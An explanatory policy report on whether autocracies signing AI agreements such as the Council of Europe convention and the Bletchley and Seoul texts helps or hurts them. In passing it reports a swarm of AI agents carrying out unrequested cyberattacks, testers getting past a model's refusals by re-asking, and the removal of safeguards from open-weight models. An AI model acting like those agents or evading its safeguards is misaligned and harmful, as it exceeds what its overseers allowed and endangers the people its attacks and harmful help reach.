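# Whether autocratic states make AI safety agreements stronger or weaker by signing them

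## AI agreements and the autocracies that have signed them

Since 2021, governments have endorsed several international texts on artificial intelligence. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that year. Four summits of governments and AI companies followed, at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), and each ended in a declaration. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature.

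Autocracies have signed AI agreements alongside democracies. In this report, an autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers in free and fair elections. Some observers think these signatures make an agreement meaningless, because a government that spies on its critics is endorsing principles it does not intend to keep. Others reply that an agreement cannot control a dangerous technology unless all the states building it join. The effect of a signature depends largely on what it commits a government to do, and most of these agreements commit governments to very little.

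### From signature to legal duty

The only treaty in the group is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the "convention").

By signing a treaty, a state formally declares its support for the text. For most treaties, including this one, signing does not yet oblige the state to carry the text out. Under the general law of treaties, the state must only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, which means agreeing to be legally bound. A domestic decision, often a vote in parliament, usually comes before ratification. The EU signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* file records a consent vote of 455 in favour and 101 against, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified twenty months after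 signing, on 15 May 2026. Ukraine signed in May 2025, but its parliament has not yet voted.

A state that ratifies the convention is not bound by it until it enters into force. That requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month wait. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

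By late 2026, the convention was still far from that threshold. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page in the Dutch Treaty Database, the Dutch government's official register, listed 21 signatories in late October (20 states and the EU), one ratification, and no date of entry into force. Albania was the last to sign, on 15 June 2026. The Council of Europe had announced no further signatures or ratifications by the end of November. Even if four member states ratified before the end of December, the treaty would not take effect until April 2027.

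The United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and France has not signed in its own name. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly named all three among the ratifying countries and gave 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force. A Council of Europe leaflet imprecisely counts "all G7 members" among the signatories, although France, Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

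Moldova, Canada and Israel described their work towards ratification at an April meeting of the committee that looks after the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). The report records no such statement from Georgia, Ukraine or Bosnia and Herzegovina, the three autocracies that had signed by then.

### What the convention requires

The convention covers the use of AI by public authorities and by private firms acting for them. The Council of Europe's summary lists seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, reliability, and safe innovation. The more concrete duties concern people affected by AI systems. If a welfare office used a model to flag benefit claims as fraudulent, the state would have to ensure that the office documented the system and gave claimants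 enough information to challenge both the flag and the use of the model. Claimants would also need an authority to complain to. Someone would have to repeatedly assess the model's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take steps to reduce them. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Governments may also ban or suspend particular uses of AI.

The convention sets a looser rule for private companies acting on their own account. A state may apply the convention's provisions to them directly or take "other measures" that serve the same ends. Norway and the EU have chosen direct application, the EU through its 2024 AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

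The convention has wide exemptions. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It covers research and development only where testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A state can sometimes narrow its duties further with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some of a treaty's obligations for that state. Whether a statement is a reservation depends on its effect, not on what the state calls it. The convention permits only one kind, intended for federal states. The statements by the EU, Norway and Ukraine on private companies choose between options that the convention offers, although the Dutch Treaty Database's log of changes files the EU's and Ukraine's statements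 under "reservation". Ukraine also stated that the convention will not apply to the territory Russia occupies until Ukraine regains control of it. No autocracy has so far used a reservation to reduce the duties it signed up to. Ratification will be a harder test, because the duties will then start to constrain the states that signed.

### Who checks

A state complies with an agreement when its conduct matches what the agreement requires, whether or not the agreement caused that conduct. For example, a government that has never used AI to decide benefit claims already complies with rules on that use. Judging whether a treaty works therefore means asking whether the state complies and whether it would have done so without the treaty.

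A Conference of the Parties, made up of official representatives of the states that have ratified, will oversee the convention. Each state must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss the reports, hold public hearings and issue findings and recommendations. It cannot impose fines, and the convention has no court of its own where a person harmed by an AI system could sue a government. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported at the first signing that commentators said the text lacked enforcement mechanisms and contained loopholes. Governments will in effect review one another. That can work where they are willing to embarrass each other, but it also makes reluctant governments reviewers.

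The conference will not exist until the convention enters into force. In the meantime, a Council of Europe steering committee on new technologies oversees the convention, and its members include states that have not signed. Türkiye has not signed but has a seat on the committee's bureau, and a delegate from Azerbaijan, another non-signatory, sits on a drafting group on digital addiction. Egypt, which is not a Council of Europe member, has asked for observer status, as has South Korea.

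At its April 2026 meeting, the committee admitted 34 outside organisations as observers, but Türkiye objected to a 35th, the International Network Against Cyber Hate. On 16 April the committee unanimously accepted the objection. The next day the Netherlands had the matter reopened, but the members could not agree unanimously on whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers, and they postponed the decision until June. The minutes do not give Türkiye's reasons. The matter was small, and democracies object to observers too, but the unanimity rule allowed a single government that had not signed to hold up the decision for weeks.

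### How to tell which signatories are autocracies

This section uses the regime classification published by the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 country experts score states on hundreds of questions about elections, courts, media and civil liberties, and the institute's researchers use the scores to sort states into four classes. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but with too little fairness or freedom of expression and association for them to count as free and fair. An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and equal civil liberties.

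*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It places eight of the autocracies and 13 of the democracies in a "grey zone", so close to the dividing line that measurement error alone could have put them on the wrong side. The true number of autocracies could therefore be anywhere from 84 to 105. In a commentary in the same volume, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand by the data but object to inflated language and too little attention to uncertainty. Their criticism applies more to claims about global trends than to how any one state is classified, but it is a good reason to separate borderline cases from firm ones.

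Albania and Bosnia and Herzegovina are the borderline autocracies among the convention's signatories, while Moldova and North Macedonia are just barely democracies. Nord and colleagues clearly classify Georgia as an electoral autocracy. The Messenger (2026), a Georgian newspaper, summarised V-Dem's account of the country as a decline that began around 2016 and steepened between 2023 and 2025. Ukraine is also clearly an electoral autocracy in the data, but its case has little in common with Georgia's. It has held no national election since Russia's full-scale invasion because martial law forbids it.

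The table shows each state's V-Dem class for 2025 and whether it signed the convention, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. The last two are the summit texts that dealt most directly with safety.

| State | V-Dem class, 2025 | Convention (treaty) | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Electoral autocracy, borderline | Signed June 2026 | No | No |
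| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Electoral autocracy, borderline | Signed December 2025 | No | No |
| China | Closed autocracy | No | Yes | No |
| Georgia | Electoral autocracy | Signed September 2024 | No | No |
| India | Electoral autocracy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Electoral autocracy, borderline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mexico | Electoral autocracy, borderline | No | No | Yes |
| Philippines | Electoral autocracy | No | Yes | Yes |
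| Rwanda | Electoral autocracy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Türkiye | Electoral autocracy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ukraine | Electoral autocracy | Signed May 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | No | Yes | Yes |

The classes are those of 2025, and some states have moved since they signed. Indonesia crossed into autocracy only recently, after Bletchley.

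The other texts are harder to put in a table of signatures. UNESCO's 193 member states, including Russia and every country in the table, adopted its recommendation together in November 2021 rather than signing it individually. About sixty countries and organisations signed the Paris statement, including China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The most recent declaration came from the New Delhi summit, hosted by India, an electoral autocracy.

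### Do autocracies prefer texts that do not bind?

By V-Dem's 2025 classification, ten of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are autocracies, as are ten of the 27 that endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement. Four of the 20 states that have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention are autocracies, two of them borderline. No closed autocracy has signed the convention and no autocracy has ratified it, so none has yet accepted a binding international duty written specifically for AI.

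The count is misleading in one respect, though, because a state can sign the convention now only if it belongs to the Council of Europe or took part in the drafting. Other states must wait until the treaty is in force and then receive an invitation. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cannot be invited yet, so their absence is not a refusal to sign.

It is fairer to compare only states that could choose whether to sign. Nineteen Council of Europe members are outside the EU. Seven of them are autocracies by V-Dem's measure, of which four have signed (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine) and three have not (Azerbaijan, Serbia and Türkiye). Of the other twelve, which include four microstates that V-Dem does not classify, all but Monaco have signed. Mexico, the only autocracy among the non-European states that took part in the drafting, has not signed, but neither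 have Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica or Peru.

Autocracies seem more hesitant to sign when the text is a treaty, even when they are allowed to join. The numbers are very small, so a single signature from Serbia or Turkey would change them a good deal. The four autocracies that did sign are also unusual in that three are formal candidates for EU membership and the fourth, Georgia, was nominally one when it signed. They may have signed more to please the EU than because of any view about AI.

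The table leaves out Hungary, which Nord and colleagues class as an electoral autocracy for 2025. Hungary has not signed the convention itself, but the EU has ratified it, and agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states under EU law. Hungary will therefore come under the convention when it enters into force.

### Safety duties and rights duties

The texts also differ in the kinds of duties they contain, which complicates the comparison. Safety duties limit dangers that cross borders. A promise to test a powerful model before release, to keep it from helping someone build a biological weapon, or to stop it escaping human control protects people abroad as much as those at home. Rights duties limit how a government treats its own people. They cover whether it may score them, watch them or refuse them a benefit by algorithm, and whether they can complain when it does.

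A state that breaks a safety duty puts its neighbours at risk, which gives them a selfish reason to object. Breaking a rights duty mostly harms the state's own residents, so other governments lose little by ignoring it. A ruler who fears losing power also risks more by keeping a rights duty than a safety duty, because letting citizens contest a surveillance system might weaken the ruler's position, while testing a model for dangerous biology does not.

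Most of the convention's duties concern rights. Its principle of reliability and its rules on risk assessment address safety to some extent, but its exemptions for defence and for research and development cover much of the activity from which cross-border dangers would arise, including most of the work of building a new frontier model. The Bletchley and Seoul texts concentrate instead on severe risks from the most capable systems, such as misuse in cyberattacks or biotechnology and loss of human control.

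The line is not always sharp. One audit can check a model for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, and a surveillance system that a government tests on its own population may later be sold abroad and affect people there too.

The only binding agreement, the convention, is about rights, and the summit texts on safety are not binding. If autocracies stay out of the convention, that alone does not show whether they object to its legal force or its subject. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia all accepted the UNESCO recommendation, which deals heavily with rights but is not binding. This suggests that rights language alone does not keep autocracies away. How they would respond to a binding treaty on AI safety is unknown, because no government has yet had one to sign.

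## The case that autocratic members weaken an agreement

Some people who object to autocratic members would prefer no binding agreement on AI. Others want democracies to agree among themselves and admit other states later, if those states meet the standards.

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) takes the harder line, arguing that a treaty would endanger the American lead in AI because it would hold back the United States but not its rivals. McBride and Thierer consider that lead vital to American security and good for the rest of the world. Keegan McBride lectures on AI and government at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets.

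McBride and Thierer doubt that governments without liberal values would join a serious agreement, and cite China's refusal to sign a non-binding blueprint on military AI. If such a government did join, other members could not verify its compliance. Monitoring works for nuclear weapons because the components are scarce, expensive or hard to move. Checking an AI system would require deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments guard closely. Countries also cheat when they feel threatened. McBride and Thierer conclude that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" and instead give those nations a chance to work together on weakening international norms, as they say Russia and China have done with norms for the internet. They welcome talks on AI safety but think the United States would be foolish to accept formal limits.

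Two of these claims are compatible only if autocracies join loose agreements and stay out of strict ones, since a government that never joins cannot weaken an agreement from inside. The AI texts signed so far seem to fit this pattern roughly, though there are very few of them.

### An agreement among democracies

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, set out the most detailed plan for a smaller agreement in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members of his coalition would coordinate their rules on the most dangerous models, help defend each other, share chips and chipmaking equipment, and deny both to adversaries. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries willing to meet its standards in return for the benefits. Amodei hopes the whole world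 will eventually join, but he thinks the coalition is worth building even if it does not, because it would put democracies in the best position to contain repressive governments.

Amodei may be right, but he is not a neutral judge of the question, because Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would gain from denying them chips.

Amodei has since become more open to dealing with autocracies. Louis Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei thought it impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety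 standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Mark Kennedy (2025), in *Outrunning the Dragon Means Running Together*, favours a more modest accord among democracies on data and AI standards, which would be narrow enough to be practical and could expand. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and former Meta executive, told the interview site Thought Economics that he would ideally like the United States, India and Europe, which he calls the major "techno-democracies", to agree on basic guardrails, including for training large AI models. V-Dem classes India as an autocracy, so an agreement that used its classification to admit only democracies would exclude one of Clegg's three founding members.

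Governments could avoid that problem by choosing partners for their loyalty instead, and the United States may be doing so. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a draft American letter, seen by Reuters, that warned dozens of countries they could not belong to the US-led AI coalition if they also signed up to China's framework. That condition does not depend on how a government treats its citizens. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from Science and Technology Daily, another Chinese state source, reports that the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in November 2026 on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. These subjects fit Amodei's ideas about chips but not those about repression.

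Jordan Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government had joined. This is the main argument for wide membership, which the next section sets out. The case against autocratic members rests on four mechanisms, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Weaker texts to win reluctant states

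Suppose forty governments are negotiating, by consensus, a duty to have outsiders test every powerful AI model before release. Thirty-five would accept the duty, but five refuse to let outsiders in. The chair can go ahead without the five, or can rewrite the duty so that each government arranges testing "as appropriate". The rewrite would let the five sign without changing anything they do, but the other thirty-five would then owe less than they were willing to promise. The larger agreement would have less depth, which is how far an agreement requires its members to depart from what they would have done without it.

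Some evidence links open membership to less emphasis on rights and safety, relative to sovereignty, development and openness. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored fifteen AI agreements and institutions. Each score was the text's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness minus its emphasis on rights and safety. The four bodies that screen members by shared values, including the Council of Europe's convention, scored between −1.0 and −1.5. The four that are open to every state scored between 0 and +2.0. China's planned World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would admit any sovereign state, scored +2.0. Guey and colleagues describe its approach as "accepting normative thinness as the price of breadth".

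However, their score measures a text's emphasis, not how much it demands. A text with full marks on all five themes would score 3 − 2 = +1, which is what UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics received. A text that dropped rights can get the same score as one that kept them and added development. China also wrote two of the four open texts itself, so they are weak evidence of what happens when autocracies and democracies negotiate together.

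The mechanism would look doubtful if a text negotiated with autocracies were as demanding as a similar one negotiated without them. UNESCO's recommendation comes close to being such a text. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Russia, Iran and other countries strongly opposed parts of it, mainly because they wanted governments to keep the leading role over companies, experts and campaigners. All the member states adopted it anyway. But the recommendation is not binding, and governments more readily accept strong wording they don't have to carry out. A later section covers how wide membership has changed the wording of binding treaties.

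Democracies also weaken texts on their own. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, spent 2023 and 2024 discussing the risks of AI, but its 2025 statement dealt almost entirely with the benefits. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, put the Trump administration first among the causes of this shift. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI at a White House summit in September 2026, while Donald Trump resisted curbs. Any member that other governments badly want to keep can weaken a text, so excluding autocracies removes only some of the pressure to do so.

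Both safety duties and rights duties can be weakened, but probably by different countries. Autocracies have the most to fear from duties that let citizens challenge the state. The leading country in AI, currently the United States, has the most to lose from limits on the most powerful models.

### Cover against criticism

A signature may also help a repressive government deflect criticism. The government risks little by signing a text it does not intend to follow, because nobody checks whether it complies. When journalists or foreign ministers object to its conduct, it points to the signature. Governments that would rather protect their trade with it then have an excuse to drop the subject, and the repression continues under less pressure.

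One argument is that an autocratic state can use its membership in an agreement to deflect criticism. This argument comes from older disputes about human rights treaties, but it is easy to apply to AI. McBride, Thierer and Amodei do not make it. In 2021, China accepted a UNESCO recommendation that opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes how security agencies in China's Xinjiang region have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications against the population. A Chinese diplomat could answer questions about Xinjiang by citing the UNESCO vote.

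This mechanism works only if someone criticises China less because of that vote. The UN's human rights office still published a severe assessment of China's conduct in Xinjiang in August 2022, nine months after UNESCO adopted the text. Signing may provide better cover for smaller countries that attract less scrutiny. Georgia, for example, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention while its democracy was in steep decline. If signing provides cover, Georgian ministers should be citing the convention to their European critics, and those critics should be easing off.

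If criticism grew after a government signed, because campaigners could quote its own promise, that would count against the idea that signing shields governments from criticism. Signs that rulers expect signing to harm them would also count against it. Azerbaijan, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed the convention. They may simply not care about it, but it would be odd not to sign if signing reduced criticism and had no downside. Studies of what governments do after ratifying human rights treaties, which a later section covers, test this more directly.

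Democracies can also use a signature as cover. A democratic government could cite the convention when someone questions a surveillance programme, then rely on the convention's national security exemption.

Using a signature as cover for breaches is mainly a problem with duties to protect rights, because other governments lose little by ignoring those breaches. But a state that signed a safety duty might still refuse inspection by arguing that it had already promised to comply.

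### Votes, posts and the meaning of words

Members of an agreement usually get a seat in the body that runs it, which writes guidance, elects chairs, admits observers and issues findings about members. If that body needs unanimity, a single government can block any of this. A group of governments can have more influence by voting together and filling posts. Members can also change what the agreement means over time, because the general law of treaties requires interpreters to take account of any shared understanding shown by how the parties apply the text. They could therefore narrow a duty without amending it.

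Autocratic members could weaken an agreement by interpreting the word "safety" to suit their own aims. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), Kevin Allison, a fellow of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, discussed his expectations for the September summit between Trump and Xi. He wrote that the two sides define risk differently and that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. A government with that concern could read a duty to make AI "safe" as a reason to censor chatbots. McBride and Thierer ask who would decide what "safe" and "fair" mean, and fear that a global accord could limit speech that the American constitution protects. For that to happen, democracies would have to accept the autocratic reading or give up some of their own protections, and a national court could stop them.

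Türkiye's objection to an observer in April 2026 is a small example. But Türkiye had its seat as a member of the Council of Europe, not as a signatory, so excluding it from the convention would not have taken away that seat.

Governments outside an agreement can also build a rival one. China announced a new AI organisation in July 2025, which Guey and colleagues interpret as a dissatisfied state creating an institution to contest the rules of existing ones. So far the organisation has a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no specified budget or voting rules. Anthropic argues that the countries that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it. If so, China's influence depends more on its laboratories than on treaty membership, and excluding it from a treaty would do little to reduce it.

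The best test would compare a body's decisions before and after autocracies joined. If its findings stayed as critical and its guidance as strict, the autocracies' membership would not matter much. Researchers would need to look at democracies in the same way. *The Atlantic Declaration Action Plan*, from the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy, a British research centre, mentions reported efforts by the American and British governments to keep campaigners and other civil society groups out of the drafting of the convention.

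Autocratic members could weaken an agreement's rights duties because members that break those duties would help judge the breaches. They could weaken its safety duties mostly by influencing definitions and the choice of tests.

### Restraint on one side only

McBride and Thierer worry most that an agreement would restrain only the states that keep their word. Suppose democracies and autocracies all promise to slow down developing their most powerful models. In a democracy, journalists can expose a company that breaks the rules, legislators can question ministers, and courts can enforce the law. An autocratic government can secretly break its promise with less risk of exposure at home. If nobody can inspect its laboratories, it continues at full speed and overtakes the countries that slowed down.

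Amodei accepts part of this argument. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead over Chinese projects allows. In May 2026 Anthropic put that lead at several months or more. If it were six months, and American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies did not, the lead would be gone within a year.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but he thinks Amodei never shows why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. A country can lead in benchmark scores while trailing in factories, robots or energy. He also warns that a large American lead could frighten Beijing into acting, for example against Taiwan, before the gap became permanent.

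The argument about one-sided restraint also has a gap, because an autocracy that stays outside an agreement is no more restrained than one that signs and cheats. The argument is therefore an objection to democracies limiting themselves without proof that others are doing the same. An autocratic signature makes matters worse only if it persuades democracies to accept deeper limits than they would otherwise risk. Amodei's coalition avoids that danger because denying chips to a rival does not depend on the rival's promises. Yet Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones by exploiting loopholes in export controls and copying the abilities of American models.

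Evidence that autocracies keep safety agreements about as well as democracies, at least when someone checks, would greatly weaken the mechanism, and the record of cheating on arms control, discussed later, bears on this. American dealings with China are discouraging. In Lewis and colleagues' collection, James Lewis says that none of China's past commitments have particularly come to fruition, and Elly Rostoum thinks that whatever force the two countries' mid-2010s deal on hacking once had is "pretty much gone". Their colleague Emily Otto is more hopeful, because both countries have an interest in not losing control of AI. Days after the collection appeared, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel does not test the mechanism, because talking does not restrain either side.

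Shlomit Wagman (2026) offers the most direct reply in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other, only to be confident enough that the other is also constrained, and that a pact could provide this confidence through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. This works only if outsiders can check compliance, and McBride and Thierer think governments will not allow the necessary access. Amodei wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has committed to do so. It is much less clear that a Chinese company would let foreign evaluators in, or that its government would allow it.

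Democracies do not reliably keep their word either. In 2001, after a decade of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. In 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. The United Kingdom failed for more than a decade to carry out a 2005 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on prisoners' right to vote. Both countries also refused to sign the Paris AI summit statement, which China signed, Computer Weekly reported. In February 2026 only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI signed its declaration, according to a Reuters report carried by the Indian news site ThePrint. China did not sign, as McBride and Thierer would have expected, but neither did the United States.

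Unlike a country that signs and cheats, a country that openly refuses to sign makes its position clear, so other governments can plan accordingly. But an agreement among democracies needs the United States even more than a universal one does, because the most advanced AI companies are American. If the United States refuses or leaves, the agreement won't cover most of what it was meant to control.

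One-sided restraint matters much more for safety duties than for rights duties. A country that slows development of its most powerful models may fall behind a rival that does not, whereas letting people challenge an automated benefit decision adds some administrative cost but gives rivals hardly any advantage.

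## The case that an agreement needs autocratic members

People who want autocracies in an AI agreement argue from the dangers of AI, and seldom claim that autocratic governments keep their word. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the AI treaty proposals published since 2023 and found three common reasons for preferring international rules to national ones. The supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance will probably take several countries. Harm from AI crosses borders. Governments that compete without an agreement may neglect safety. These reasons apply to a dictatorship with advanced AI as much as to a democracy.

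The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made one of the most ambitious proposals. It would halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until someone can build it safely. The team regards the United States and China as necessary members and hopes that at least as many states will eventually join as have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers nearly every country.

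Researchers also argue that enemies have often worked together on dangerous technology out of self-interest. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

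Chinese leaders also argue for cooperation. At talks with Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Under China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. "Social system" is a diplomatic phrase for the form of government, so on this view autocracies have a right to join an agreement. Some Chinese scientists put more emphasis on the danger. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has signed joint statements with Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In the statement from the 2024 meeting in Beijing, the signatories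 recalled that scientists and governments had coordinated during the Cold War to avoid nuclear catastrophe.

China also has a self-interested reason to support limits, because a country that is a few months behind gains from any rule that slows the leader. Its proposals may still be good, but its general support for safety rules is weak evidence of which rules it would accept for its own laboratories.

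### Dangers that cross borders

Jordan Ryan points out that biological weapons threaten people whether or not their governments have joined an agreement. The same reasoning is the simplest argument for including every state that could build a dangerous AI system. The problem gets worse if a restriction drives the activity to states that have not accepted it, which is called leakage. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes several ways this could happen. A company could move its research to a country that nobody monitors. Few people can advance the most capable models, so even a handful of emigrants could give an outside project a large boost. Firms outside the agreement would also avoid the cost of safety rules and could undercut firms inside it, which would then lobby their governments to leave.

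How much this matters depends on how close the outsiders' models are to the most capable ones. Recent estimates put the leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the leading American ones. Most concern open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long such models took to match earlier top scores by proprietary ones. On 3 December he put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page ranks the Moonshot model fourth on an index that combines ten evaluations.

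Government testers have found somewhat larger gaps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports hacking tests that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in mid-2026. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, and on a long simulated attack on a company network it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated in April 2026 that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. The two institutes tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 together in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models.

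The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the British institute's short tasks but did worse on the simulated attack than an American model released seven months earlier. The estimates also compare released models, and American and Chinese companies may hold back their best models for different lengths of time. Even the largest estimated gap is short compared with the time a treaty can take. The Council of Europe's AI convention has been open for signature for more than two years and has not entered into force.

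Leaving China out of an agreement gives it an opportunity to catch up while American companies pause, but perhaps not within the months that these gaps suggest. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a pause in American releases would also slow the companies that copy them. The committee had some reason to exaggerate the copying, because it was arguing for tougher action against China, but Anthropic has made the same complaint. China is also short of advanced chips, and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, thinks its own chipmaking is probably many years behind.

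Open-weight releases also make the outsider problem harder. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model, monitor its users or stop them removing its safeguards. AISI got round DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals to help with hacking by asking again. A run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 on the American models and an estimated $1.19 on the DeepSeek model. If China stayed outside a safety agreement and its companies released an open-weight model that could help someone build a weapon, people in every member state could download it.

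This argument is strong for safety duties, but it mainly supports including China. Rwanda, Georgia and most of the other autocracies that have signed AI texts have no company near the frontier. However, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both closed autocracies, are building large data centres, where a company could rent computing power to avoid the rules. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

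The case for including autocracies is much weaker for human rights obligations, because a state that breaks them mostly harms its own residents. Exported surveillance systems and the tracking of exiles do harm people abroad, but democracies can deal with much of that through their own rules on imports and spying, even if China doesn't sign.

### What members can find out

A rule against a dangerous project does little if nobody knows the project exists. Ryan argues that verification, which means gathering evidence of compliance without relying on a member's word, requires access to the places where the risks are, including places that democracies do not trust. Membership can provide that access because international inspectors normally enter a country only with its government's consent. Ryan's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear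 material to weapons. He notes that its system was built for rivals as well as friends.

The outsiders also take more effort to watch, because members can't inspect them and have to rely on satellites, intelligence agencies, leaks and defectors. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that this burden falls hardest on smaller countries, which have less intelligence capacity of their own, and may put them off joining. Each country that joins leaves one fewer outsider to watch and helps watch the rest.

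A signature brings none of this unless the text provides for inspection, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts and the Council of Europe's convention do not. McBride and Thierer would add that no government will open its laboratories anyway. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that joint work on AI safety could help a rival build better models or expose sensitive information, and that a participant could hide a back door in shared software. They still think that research on verification methods may be one of the safer subjects for rivals to share. American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods of measuring nuclear tests during the Cold War, and this helped later arms control.

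An agreement that let foreign inspectors into Moonshot's laboratories would also have to let foreign inspectors, some of them perhaps Chinese, into OpenAI's. A refusal by the United States could defeat the arrangement as easily as a refusal by China.

Joining a human rights treaty exposes a state to hearings more than inspections. In August 2018 a UN committee was able to question Chinese officials in public about reports of mass detention in Xinjiang because China had joined the UN convention against racial discrimination in 1981. The officials denied that the detention was arbitrary or that re-education centres existed, so the hearing produced a public answer but not a truthful one. Most of what outsiders know about the camps came from former detainees, satellite images and leaked or published Chinese documents. China's membership gave critics a formal occasion to put that evidence to the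 government, which is useful, though much less so than on-site inspections.

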